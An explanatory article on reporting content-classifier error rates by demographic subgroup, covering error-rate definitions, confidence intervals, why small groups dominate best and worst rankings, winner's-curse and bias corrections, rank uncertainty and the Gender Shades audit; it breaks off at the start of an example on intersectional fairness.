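# Reporting classifier errors by demographic group: which groups to choose and why rankings of the worst and best can mislead

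## What a subgroup error report contains

A content classifier is software that estimates whether text or an image is harmful, for instance hateful, violent or sexually abusive. Its mistakes can affect some people more than others. A subgroup error report is a table of a classifier's error rates for each demographic subgroup. To make one, evaluators take test items whose correct answers they know, sort them into subgroups by an attribute such as race, sex, age or religion, and compute the error rates for each subgroup. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. Developers and auditors often then rank the subgroups and quote the worst and the best.

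On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a short document on how a model works and how well it performs, for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) picked out the most troubling figure from the card's section on demographic performance: the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. If the test images resemble real ones, they write, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected.

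### Why people publish these reports

An overall score can look fine even when a system gets every item from one group wrong. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine a test with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy for B is zero. Real cases are milder. The best known comes from the 2018 Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems did worse on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so a table by sex alone or by skin tone alone would have understated the problem. A subgroup that combines two or more attributes, such as darker-skinned women, is called an intersectional group. According to Barocas and colleagues,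 follow-up work showed that the study led the companies to address the gaps.

There is also a practical reason to report errors by group, which has less to do with fairness. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that a safety team that knows which images its classifier handles poorly can send them to human reviewers or add other safeguards. Without that knowledge, they argue, teams set cut-offs wrongly and sometimes give up on the tool. They want developers to publish error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. They base their argument partly on their own experience in the field and do not measure how much such figures help.

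European law requires less. According to the European Commission, online intermediary services have had to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year since February 2024. The underlying law, the Digital Services Act, also requires very large platforms to break the accuracy figures down by official language (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Platforms can comply without reporting any figures by race, sex or religion. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that "accuracy" is too vague, because its literal meaning, correct predictions divided by all predictions, misleads when harmful items are rare. If 8% of comments are toxic, software that never flags anything is 92% accurate.

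Practice varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a general-purpose classifier for text and images. The document gives a performance figure for each of thirteen categories of harm and acknowledges that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes, but it has no table of results by demographic group.

### From a score to an error rate

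Classifiers of this kind usually return a number and then a verdict. OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation service describes a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. A higher score means more confidence that the category applies. A frame from a war film, for example, gets a violence score above 0.8. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so the same score can have different consequences on different sites.

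The threshold is the score above which an application treats an item as harmful. If a website hides everything above 0.7, a film still that scores 0.85 disappears; if the threshold is 0.9, it stays up. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items and also sweeps in more harmless ones. (It can change which group looks worst, too, but that is a matter for later.)

Once the threshold is fixed, every test item falls into one of four cells. Here are invented counts for a subgroup of 500 items:

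| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 423 | 47 | 470 |
| Harmless items | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items the classifier misses, which is 47 of 470, or 10%. Recall is the share it catches, which is one minus the false negative rate, or 90% (423 of 470). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, which is 3 of 30, or 10%.

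Both error rates are 10%, but the false negative rate is much more reliable because it is calculated from 470 items and the false positive rate from only 30. One more missed item would raise the false negative rate to 10.2%, while one more false alarm would raise the false positive rate to 13.3%. A report is most likely to print the group's total of 500 items beside its name, but that total is not the denominator of either rate.

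In collections of ordinary posts, toxic posts are usually the scarce ones, because most posts are harmless. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a test set of 20,000 news comments, but 18,217 of them mention no identity group. Sorted by the first identity they mention, 276 concern white people, 247 Muslims, 146 Black people, 129 gay or lesbian people and 83 Jewish people. About 8% of the comments in the full collection are toxic. At that rate, the 83 comments about Jewish people would include about seven toxic ones, and the subgroup's false negative rate would be calculated from those seven. The toxic share varies by group. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports 7.99% for all comments in the same collection, 13.66% for those that mention women and 15.05% for those that mention men. Even at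 15%, the 83 comments would include only about twelve toxic ones.

A denominator can also be zero. A subgroup with no harmful items has no false negative rate, and *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) has to cover this case in its definitions. Combining attributes makes this more likely because it shrinks the subgroups. One of the paper's datasets has 5,000 hospital patients, of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and six are female, over 80 and Hispanic. The false negative rate here counts only patients who later returned to hospital, so its denominator for the last subgroup is at most six and may well be smaller.

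### Four meanings of "group"

A row that reads "Black: 10%" is ambiguous until the reader knows whose race it refers to. For content there are four candidates.

The demographic group in a report can be that of the person depicted, as in OpenAI's table for abuse images, which uses estimates of the person's age, race and sex. These estimates can be wrong, and the categories are debatable. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which is presumably what an image classifier responds to.

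For text, "group" most often means the people mentioned. The news comments above come from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive to researchers. Annotators answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes these comments, uses eight such labels, including male, female, LGBTQ, Muslim and Black. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which tries out a statistical method on the same comments, notes that a toxic comment labelled "female" refers to women but may be aimed at someone else. Errors by group mentioned still matter because classifiers can pick up on the identity word itself. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services relied disproportionately on such words to flag hate speech, which made it harder for them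 to separate harmful from benign content about the same people.

The group can also be the one the post's author belongs to. The concern is that a classifier silences people from some communities more than others, whatever they write about. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) describes how this happens to people who recount racist remarks made to them. Their posts resemble the remarks, so moderation removes these accounts of racism (false positives) and may leave racist posts up (false negatives).

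Finally, the group can be that of the rater, the person who decided whether the item counts as harmful. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) pointed out that a classifier's norms depend on the judgements in its training data, and that where some communities did little of the labelling, their views or vernacular may suffer. To study the effect, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) assembled 25,500 comments, of which a third mention African Americans, a third mention LGBTQ people and a third mention neither. Because different raters can label the same comment differently, a classifier's verdict can be an error under one group's labels and correct under another's.

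Researchers sometimes confuse the people a comment is about with the people who wrote it. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the Civil Comments labels as the gender, race and religion of the commenters, but the annotators were asked about the people mentioned in the text. A reader who believed that description would think a false positive rate for comments about women was the rate for comments by women.

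An item can be linked to one group by who is speaking and to another, or the same one, by who is mentioned. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that a language model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with 3.6% or less for other groups. The 10.4% comes from 13 false positives, which implies about 125 statements. Eight of the 13 were reclaimed slurs, which are harmless because of who is speaking, but the table sorts them by who is mentioned.

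### How far a measured rate can be off

A test set is a sample. The true rate is the error rate a subgroup would show with unlimited test items of the same kind, and the measured rate will usually miss it by some amount in one direction or the other. The standard error is the typical size of that miss. For a rate p measured on n items it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the rate's own denominator. For a 10% rate on 100 items, p(1 − p) is 0.09, dividing by 100 gives 0.0009, and the square root is 0.03, or three percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

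A confidence interval turns this into a range. The simplest 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% is a property of the procedure: over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. With few items the simple version breaks down, so many analysts prefer a formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, which cannot go below zero. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), for example, uses Wilson intervals for its subgroup error rates. For a measured rate of 10%:

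| Items in the denominator | Standard error (percentage points) | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 8.7% to 11.3% | 8.8% to 11.4% |

An error rate of 10% can mean two errors in 20 items or 200 in 2,000. Two errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate as low as 3% or as high as 30%. In the worked example above, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for the false negative rate and 5.5 for the false positive rate.

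The same arithmetic can also suggest that a gap is real. OpenAI's recall of 61.3% for Black-tagged images could have come from as few as 31 images, with 19 caught. Even then, the Wilson interval would run from about 44% to 76%, below the 84.5% for the next-lowest group. The 84.5% has its own margin of error, and singling out the lowest of several groups calls for extra caution, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by a small sample alone.

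A confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty in a result. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, attaches an interval to every result and specifies that it expresses the uncertainty that comes from testing on a small sample of a larger population. The formulas also assume that the items are independent. Thirty frames from one video contain much less information than thirty unrelated images, so the interval will be too narrow if the analyst treats them as thirty independent items. Intervals don't account for wrong labels either. Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation's results meaningless when the labels are wrong in ways that nobody can trace.

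### Three views on what to report

Small groups tend to land at both ends of a ranking by chance, and people who accept this still disagree about what to report. Some would lead with the worst-served group, much as *WILDS* scores a toxicity model by its lowest accuracy across eight identity groups. Others would report only gaps that pass a test planned in advance, similar to what Barocas and colleagues call a confirmatory evaluation, which states its hypotheses first and takes care to rule out other explanations. A third view is that all the groups should be estimated jointly, because estimates that use only a group's own labels are imprecise where labels are few, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) notes.

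## Why small groups fill both ends of a ranking

People who hold any of the three views agree that small groups often fill both ends of a ranking because their results tend to have the largest sampling errors, and results with the largest sampling errors tend to rank highest or lowest.

### Eight groups with the same true rate

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags exactly 10% of the harmless items from every group, so there is no disparity. An evaluator tests it on eight groups, the largest with 4,000 harmless items and the smallest with 20, and ranks their false positive rates. The table shows how often each group would rank worst and best if the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh items. Groups that tie share the place.

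| Harmless items | Standard error (percentage points) | Ranks worst | Ranks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 5% | 4% |
| 500 | 1.3 | 8% | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 12% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 17% | 16% |
| 50 | 4.2 | 23% | 23% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 29% | 35% |

If all eight groups were the same size, each would rank worst in 12.5% of the tests and best in 12.5%. Here, one of the four smallest groups ranks worst in just over 80% of the tests, and one of them ranks best in about 86%, although together they have less than 5% of the items.

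The smallest group ranks best or worst in nearly two out of three tests. With 20 items, its rate can only be a multiple of 5%. It has three or more false positives 32% of the time, which puts its rate at 15% or higher, a level few of the other groups ever reach. It has one or none 39% of the time, which puts its rate at 5% or lower. The group with 4,000 items rarely has a rate outside the range from 9% to 11%, so it can rank worst only when all seven others happen to have low rates.

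The same arithmetic applies to any contest between noisy estimates. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, analyzes an auction in which ten bidders estimate the value of an item worth the same to all of them, and the highest estimate wins. When the bidders' errors range in size from 0.2 to 1.1 (on a logarithmic scale), the noisiest bidder wins 20.5% of the auctions and the most precise bidder wins 0.85%. A bidder with a perfect estimate would win only if the other nine all guessed too low, which happens in one auction out of 512.

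### How the gap grows with the number of groups

More groups mean more chances for an extreme result. If N groups share a true rate and a standard error, and their measured rates follow a normal distribution, the highest rate will on average be m standard errors above the true rate, where

m = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below z. The formula takes each possible value z for one group, weights it by the chance that the other N − 1 groups all fall below it, and multiplies by N because any of the groups could be the highest. Arbuzov gives m as 1.539 for ten draws, 1.867 for twenty and 2.249 for fifty. The lowest rate is on average the same distance below the true rate, so the expected max-min gap is 2 × m × the standard error. For groups with a true rate of 10% and 100 items each, the standard error is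 three points:

| Number of identical groups | m | Expected max-min gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 13.0 |

An evaluator who tests ten groups of 100 items and finds a nine-point gap has found what ten identical groups would show on average.

The table understates what happens in practice, because evaluators who add groups usually split the same test set into smaller pieces instead of getting new items. With 4,000 items in ten groups of 400, the standard error is 1.5 points and the expected gap is 4.6. If the evaluator splits each group into four, making forty groups of 100, the expected gap is 13 points, nearly three times as large, even though the classifier and the data are the same.

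Worst-group figures are affected in the same way. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a set of image collections for studying group bias, warns that measured worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups grows, especially when each group has few examples. Part of the fall can be real, because a longer list of groups is also more likely to include one that is hard to classify.

Repeating a test on different random splits of the data can show how much of a gap between groups comes from chance. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 Americans would answer a survey question about the impact of AI. For each person, their method gives a set of likely answers that should include the real answer 90% of the time. They sorted people into 12 groups by race and education, then measured each group's coverage, meaning how often the set included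 the real answer, on 100 random splits. For their strongest model, coverage in the best and worst groups in a single split differed by 13.5 points on average. When they averaged each group's coverage over all the splits, the groups ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%, a spread of 5.6 points. Even that spread may include some noise, because every split reuses the same people.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that coverage of the worst group averaged between 85.6% and 88.4% under a method of the same family, also with a 90% target. There may have been little to explain, because a simulated procedure that meets the target exactly in every group showed about the same shortfall, mainly because the reported figure is the minimum across groups.

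*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation pipeline, notes that when several groups are compared in pairs and one is small enough, sampling noise alone will make some pair look far apart. The audit's largest gap in false positive rates was well above five percentage points but was not statistically significant. A few records can also change a study's conclusion. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used gaps between the most and least favoured groups to judge methods for making predictions fairer. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records removed only 8 of 1,235 records from one dataset and 30 of 20,000 from another. Among the remaining groups, one of the methods narrowed the gap for all six models.

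### The selection effect

When a report includes a group because it ranked worst, the group's measured rate is usually higher than its true rate. This is the selection effect, also called the winner's curse. In the eight-group example, the measured rate of the group with 20 items averages 10% over all the tests, but about 18% over the tests in which it ranks worst. For the group with 4,000 items, the average over the tests in which it ranks worst is only about 10.5%.

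Chance variation in a small group's error rate can make useless fixes look good. Suppose the developer sees the 18% error rate, retrains the classifier and tests the group on 20 new items. The new rate will be 10% on average, the group's true rate, even if the retraining did nothing.

The best-ranked group has the opposite problem: its rate is usually too good. Say it has no false positives in 20 items. The formula for the standard error then gives zero, because p(1 − p) is zero, and the simple 95% interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. But a group with a true rate of 10% has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of getting through 20 items without an error. To see how high the true rate could plausibly be, one can look for the rate at which a clean run of 20 would happen only 5% of the time:

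(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 13.9%

A classifier can make no errors on 20 items from a group and still have a true error rate near 14% for that group. The upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is 16%.

In *Inference on Winners*, the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) study how to correct the estimate for an option chosen because it did best. In their first example, researchers run a trial comparing a job-training programme with no programme and recommend whichever did better. Each option's average is an unbiased estimate on its own. But if the programme wins, its estimate must be higher than the other one. It therefore comes from a normal distribution with the lower part cut off, and tends to be too high. The ordinary confidence interval still does reasonably well with two equally precise options, but with ten or fifty it can contain the true value much less often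 than it should.

Their main remedy finds the true value for which an estimate as high as the winner's would be typical, given that it had to beat the runner-up. If the winner is far ahead, the correction nearly disappears, so in a subgroup report, a group that really is much worse than the rest keeps almost the same figure. A second remedy, called projection, makes the interval wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, and a hybrid of the two often gives a shorter interval than either. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on matching donations to a charity, their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval.

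The simplest remedy is to choose the worst group using half the data and report its error rate on the other half. This removes the selection effect but halves the data behind the published rate, so a group of 20 items would have only ten.

### Counties, schools and maps

People made these mistakes long before they had classifiers to test. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, collects cases in which they overlooked the effect of sample size on variation. (The equation is the one for the standard error, which he traces to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1730.)

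The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest both tend to be rural and to lie in the Midwest, South and West, and some are next door to each other. Wainer attributes both extremes to small populations, rather than to clean air and fresh food where rates are low or poverty and a lack of good medical care where they are high. A county of 100 inhabitants with no cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest.

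Wainer's second example concerns schools. In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began to support small schools across the United States, and one argument for them was that they are unusually common among the top performers. Wainer and a colleague checked the fifth-grade reading scores of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. The 50 smallest schools, 3% of the total, included six of the top 50 and nine of the bottom 50, where one would expect one or two of each. Overall, there was no apparent relation between size and performance. In eleventh grade, small schools were again overrepresented at both ends, but students at larger schools did better on average. Small schools can therefore be overrepresented at both ends even when average performance differs by size, and looking only at the ends would not reveal that difference.

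Adjusting the rates for sample size can overcorrect, so that large groups are over-represented at the ends of the ranking instead. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, simulated kidney-cancer deaths in every US county, with true rates that did not depend on population. The average county had 80,000 people, but the tenth of counties with the highest observed rates averaged 16,000. They then applied shrinkage, which pulls each county's rate towards the national average, most strongly where the population is small. The tenth with the highest adjusted rates averaged 190,000 people. The adjusted rates are still usually better estimates of each county's true rate.

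Marking the counties that differ significantly from the average does not solve the problem either, because in a very large county even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Gelman and Price could remove the artefact by drawing several maps, each showing one plausible set of true rates, but they thought most audiences would find these confusing. They knew of no satisfactory way to make a single map for general use. A ranked table of subgroups has the same problem, because any rule that sorts by one number will favour some sample sizes.

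### Correcting a summary of the gaps

When there are dozens of groups, people often want one number for how much the rates differ. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call such numbers meta-metrics. They found five in research papers and software and added a sixth, the variance. In the table, K is the number of groups.

| Summary | How to calculate it | Where Lum and colleagues found it |
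|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Highest rate minus lowest | Microsoft's Fairlearn |
| Max-min ratio | Highest rate divided by lowest | Fairlearn, a research paper |
| Max absolute difference | Largest distance of any group from the average | Research papers |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the average | A research paper |
| Variance | Squared distances from the average, summed and divided by K − 1 | Nowhere; their own addition |
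| Generalized entropy index | Average of (rate ÷ average rate)^α − 1, divided by α(α − 1), for a chosen α | IBM's AI Fairness 360, LinkedIn's LiFT |

All six have an upward statistical bias, meaning that on average they exceed the value the true rates would give. Lum and colleagues prove this for the mean absolute deviation with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average absolute value of a quantity is at least as large as the absolute value of its average. Suppose two groups have the same true rate, but by chance the first group's measured rate is three points above the second's half the time and three points below it the other half. The average difference is zero, but the average *absolute* difference is three points, because taking absolute values stops the errors from cancelling. A similar argument applies to the max absolute difference.

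The variance has an exact formula, which is why they chose to work with it:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average of the squared standard errors

For ten groups of 100 items with a true rate of 10%, each squared standard error is 9 (in squared percentage points). The measured rates would have an expected variance of 9 even though the true rates are identical. Small groups contribute most of the excess variance because each group's squared standard error counts equally in the average. In the eight-group example, the group with 20 items contributes 56% of the excess.

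The correction averages the groups' estimated squared standard errors and subtracts that average from the measured variance. If the result is negative, it is set to zero. Lum and colleagues credit the idea to William Cochran, who used it in 1954 to combine experiments. The correction is less reliable for very small groups. A group with no errors gets an estimated standard error of zero, so the correction subtracts nothing for it, although it may be the noisiest group in the table.

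Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups, with true rates spread evenly up to 90%. Across 1,000 runs per setting, every uncorrected summary came out too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups. This can mislead a developer who wants to know which attribute matters more. If a table has 15 age groups and 40 languages, with people spread evenly over the groups, the language gap will look bigger even when the true rates vary equally by age and by language. Comparisons are harder to predict when group sizes are uneven.

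A correct estimate also needs an interval around it, and here the usual tool fails. Bootstrapping means drawing new samples from the test data at random, with replacement, and recalculating the figure each time. The middle 95% of the results serve as the interval. The trouble is that the measured rates already contain one round of sampling noise, and the redrawing adds a second. For a group with true rate μ and n items, the variance of a redrawn rate is

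2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

which is nearly twice the original μ(1 − μ)/n. The simple correction subtracts one round of noise, so the redrawn results stay too high. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds, using the formula above with the redrawn rate in place of μ. They call this the double-corrected estimator.

They tested the intervals on 100 simulated groups. The groups had either 50 items each or between 10 and 90, and true rates that were either all 80% or spread from 10% to 90%. A good 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of the runs:

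| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal true rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal true rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal true rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal true rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the true rates were equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval excluded the possibility that the groups were equal in all 1,000 runs. The double-corrected intervals did well in all four scenarios, but the conditions were favourable, with 100 groups and no group smaller than ten.

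Lum and colleagues finally turned to a real dataset, Adult Income, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 87.3% of the rest. They compared five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age. The groups varied greatly in size. White people made up 86% of the test set, the smallest racial group 0.9%, and the oldest age group 0.1%, or about 15 people. For recall, the uncorrected intervals lay wholly above zero for both race and age, which would normally count as strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

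That result does not show that the model treated the groups equally. An interval that includes zero also includes other values, and Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee a fair system. The variance also does not show which group is worst off, and most readers of a subgroup report want to know that.

### How uncertain a rank is

A rank calculated from estimates is also an estimate, and it can have its own interval. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) developed a way to construct one in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods*. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) provide the software in *csranks*, with an example that uses the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 37 countries from the 2018 PISA study, an international comparison of schools.

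The United Kingdom ranked 13th of 37 countries. To estimate where it might really stand, the method takes the difference between the UK's score and that of each other country, and puts a margin of error around each difference. The margins are wider than usual because all 36 intervals should be right at the same time with 95% probability. A simulation of the sampling noise determines how much wider. Six countries scored clearly higher than the UK, 14 scored clearly lower, and the other 16 were within the margin of error. The 95% confidence set for the UK's rank therefore runs from 7 (below the six higher countries) to 23 (above the 14 lower ones).

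The method can also list every country that might belong in the top five, and it listed twelve. The ranks at the bottom of the table were much more certain. Colombia's set contained only last place, and Mexico's and Chile's contained two ranks each. The ends of a ranking can be informative when the scores there are far apart relative to their errors.

In the eight-group example, suppose the group with 20 items shows a false positive rate of 15% and the others are near 10%. Its standard error is about eight points, so none of the differences is clear, and the confidence set for its rank covers the whole table, from 1 to 8. This calculation is rough because the standard version of the method relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares clinical prediction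 models, shows the same problem with a different measure. In its simulations, the theoretical detection rates were reasonably close to the actual ones only when subgroups had about 200 items or more.

Rankings mislead mostly when they compare many small units. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods* (2022), a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, describes a re-examination by Mogstad and colleagues of US rankings of places by how well poor children do later in life. The ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones held up fairly well, but the ranking of counties was largely uninformative. A housing programme in the Seattle area had encouraged families to move to neighbourhoods in the top third, but 395 of the 397 neighbourhoods could plausibly have belonged there. The brief concludes that such programmes often move people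 around "to little or no effect".

Andrews and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar data. They estimated how the top third of neighbourhoods in each of the 50 largest commuting zones does on average, correcting for the winner's curse. The corrected estimates were lower and less certain than the uncorrected ones but still strongly indicated gains from moving to those neighbourhoods. The two findings are compatible because the listed neighbourhoods can be better on average than the rest even though it may be impossible to tell whether any one of them belongs on the list. Likewise, the ten worst-ranked subgroups out of forty could be worse off on average even if nobody can say which of them is the worst.

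### Real gaps that noise hides

Noise can hide real gaps as well as create false ones, and people who want the worst-served group to come first have good reason to insist on this.

If the classifier in the eight-group example instead wrongly flagged 20% of harmless items from the smallest group, twice the rate for everyone else, that group, with its 20 items, would rank worst in about 75% of the tests. In 21% of the tests, it would have two or fewer false positives, a measured rate of 10% or less, and would rank in the middle or closer to the best end. It would rank best in about 6% of the tests. A reader who looked only at the two ends of those rankings would either miss the one group that has a problem or wrongly conclude that the classifier serves it best.

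*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites surveys that find that analysts who ignore sampling error both raise false alarms over random fluctuations and miss harms. The missed harms it mentions are small but significant disparities in large groups. These are easy to overlook in a ranking, because a large group with a true rate of 12% will often rank behind small groups whose measured rates are high by chance. The large group may also account for many more wrongly flagged posts than any of those small groups.

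A small group's test result does not establish whether the classifier works well or badly for that group. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about using AI-generated answers in place of survey respondents, says that a subgroup of thirty people "cannot support a strong validity claim in either direction". Dismissing a bad figure as noise and then accepting a good one from the same 30 items would be inconsistent.

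Statistical adjustment does not restore the missing information. Gelman and Price give the example of a health department that maps radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, to decide where to focus a public information campaign. In counties where few homes have been measured, the adjusted estimates all lie close to the average, even if some of those counties have quite high levels. A region of such counties looks uniformly safe on the map, so the department may overlook it.

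More items help with both problems. If the small group with the 20% true rate had 50 harmless items instead of 20, the chance of a measured rate of 10% or less would fall from 21% to about 5%. With 200 items, it would be well under 0.1%.

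## The case for leading with the worst-served group

Evaluators have to choose a headline figure even while they wait for more test items. People who favor leading with the worst-served group focus on the person harmed by the error. Wrongly removing a woman's harmless post harms her no less when few people share her age, race and religion, but errors in such a small group barely change the overall rate.

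They also distrust requiring statistical significance, because large groups meet that requirement more easily. Suppose the normal false positive rate is 10% and an evaluator reports a group only if its rate differs significantly from that, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. A group with 2,000 harmless items and a true rate of 12% would be reported about 83% of the time. A group with 20 harmless items and a true rate of 20% would need at least six false positives to be reported, which would happen in only 20% of tests. The evaluator would report the smaller problem four times as often as the larger one, only because that group had more items. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit framework for clinical risk models, flags groups that are too small instead of testing them, and warns that a weak estimate is not evidence that no disparity exists.

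Rodriguez and colleagues take this approach to OpenAI's figures for abuse images. They treat the low recall for Black-tagged images as a serious concern about unequal protection. They credit OpenAI for publishing the figure and expect the company to investigate the causes and show improvement.

### Gender Shades

Much of this view's influence comes from one audit. In spring 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three gender-guessing systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing photo collections contained few darker-skinned women. One US government benchmark, IJB-A, had about 22 among its 500 people. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had many women and because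 together they covered both ends of the range of skin tones.

A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the three darkest types counted as "darker". Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries, each category covers many skin tones, and default camera settings suit lighter skin. The table shows the share of faces that each company's software misclassified. The group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

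| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Companies could have advertised overall accuracies of 88% to 94%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors.

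This ranking does not have the weaknesses of the rankings in the previous section. It covers only four groups, all of similar size, and Buolamwini and Gebru explained why they chose them. If four groups of about 300 people had the same true error rate, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average under four percentage points. The actual gaps were between 20 and 35 points. Even the smallest gap between the worst-served group and the next, Microsoft's 14.8 points between darker women and darker men, is more than five standard errors. The best-served group is less certain. Face++ had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker men, but its rate on lighter men was 0.8%, and each figure comes from two or three misclassified faces.

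Image quality could have explained the gaps, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker people. The three companies' error rates for darker women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, and none had an error rate above 5.7% for any other group. They concluded that image quality did not fully explain the gaps, but left open whether the cause was skin tone itself or something associated with it, such as face shape or hairstyle.

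On the older IJB-A benchmark, with its 22 darker women and 80 darker men, Microsoft's 14.8-point gap between the two groups would have been about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual standard. Waiting for a significant result could have left the gap unreported, even though the software would have been just as bad for darker women.

A re-audit in August 2018 tested new versions from all three companies on the same portraits. Error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Darker women were still the worst-served group at all three, although Microsoft's remaining gap amounts to about four faces. The re-audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. They misclassified 31.4% and 22.5%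 of darker women, respectively, and no lighter men.

So the same group came last at five companies. But because the re-audit used the same faces, it could not show that the improvements would carry over to other photographs. A later US government test of 189 face-recognition algorithms covered a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and they were often highest for African American women.

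### Fair by race, fair by sex, unfair by both

Some disparities are completely invisible until an evaluator combines two attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example that works like this with false positives:

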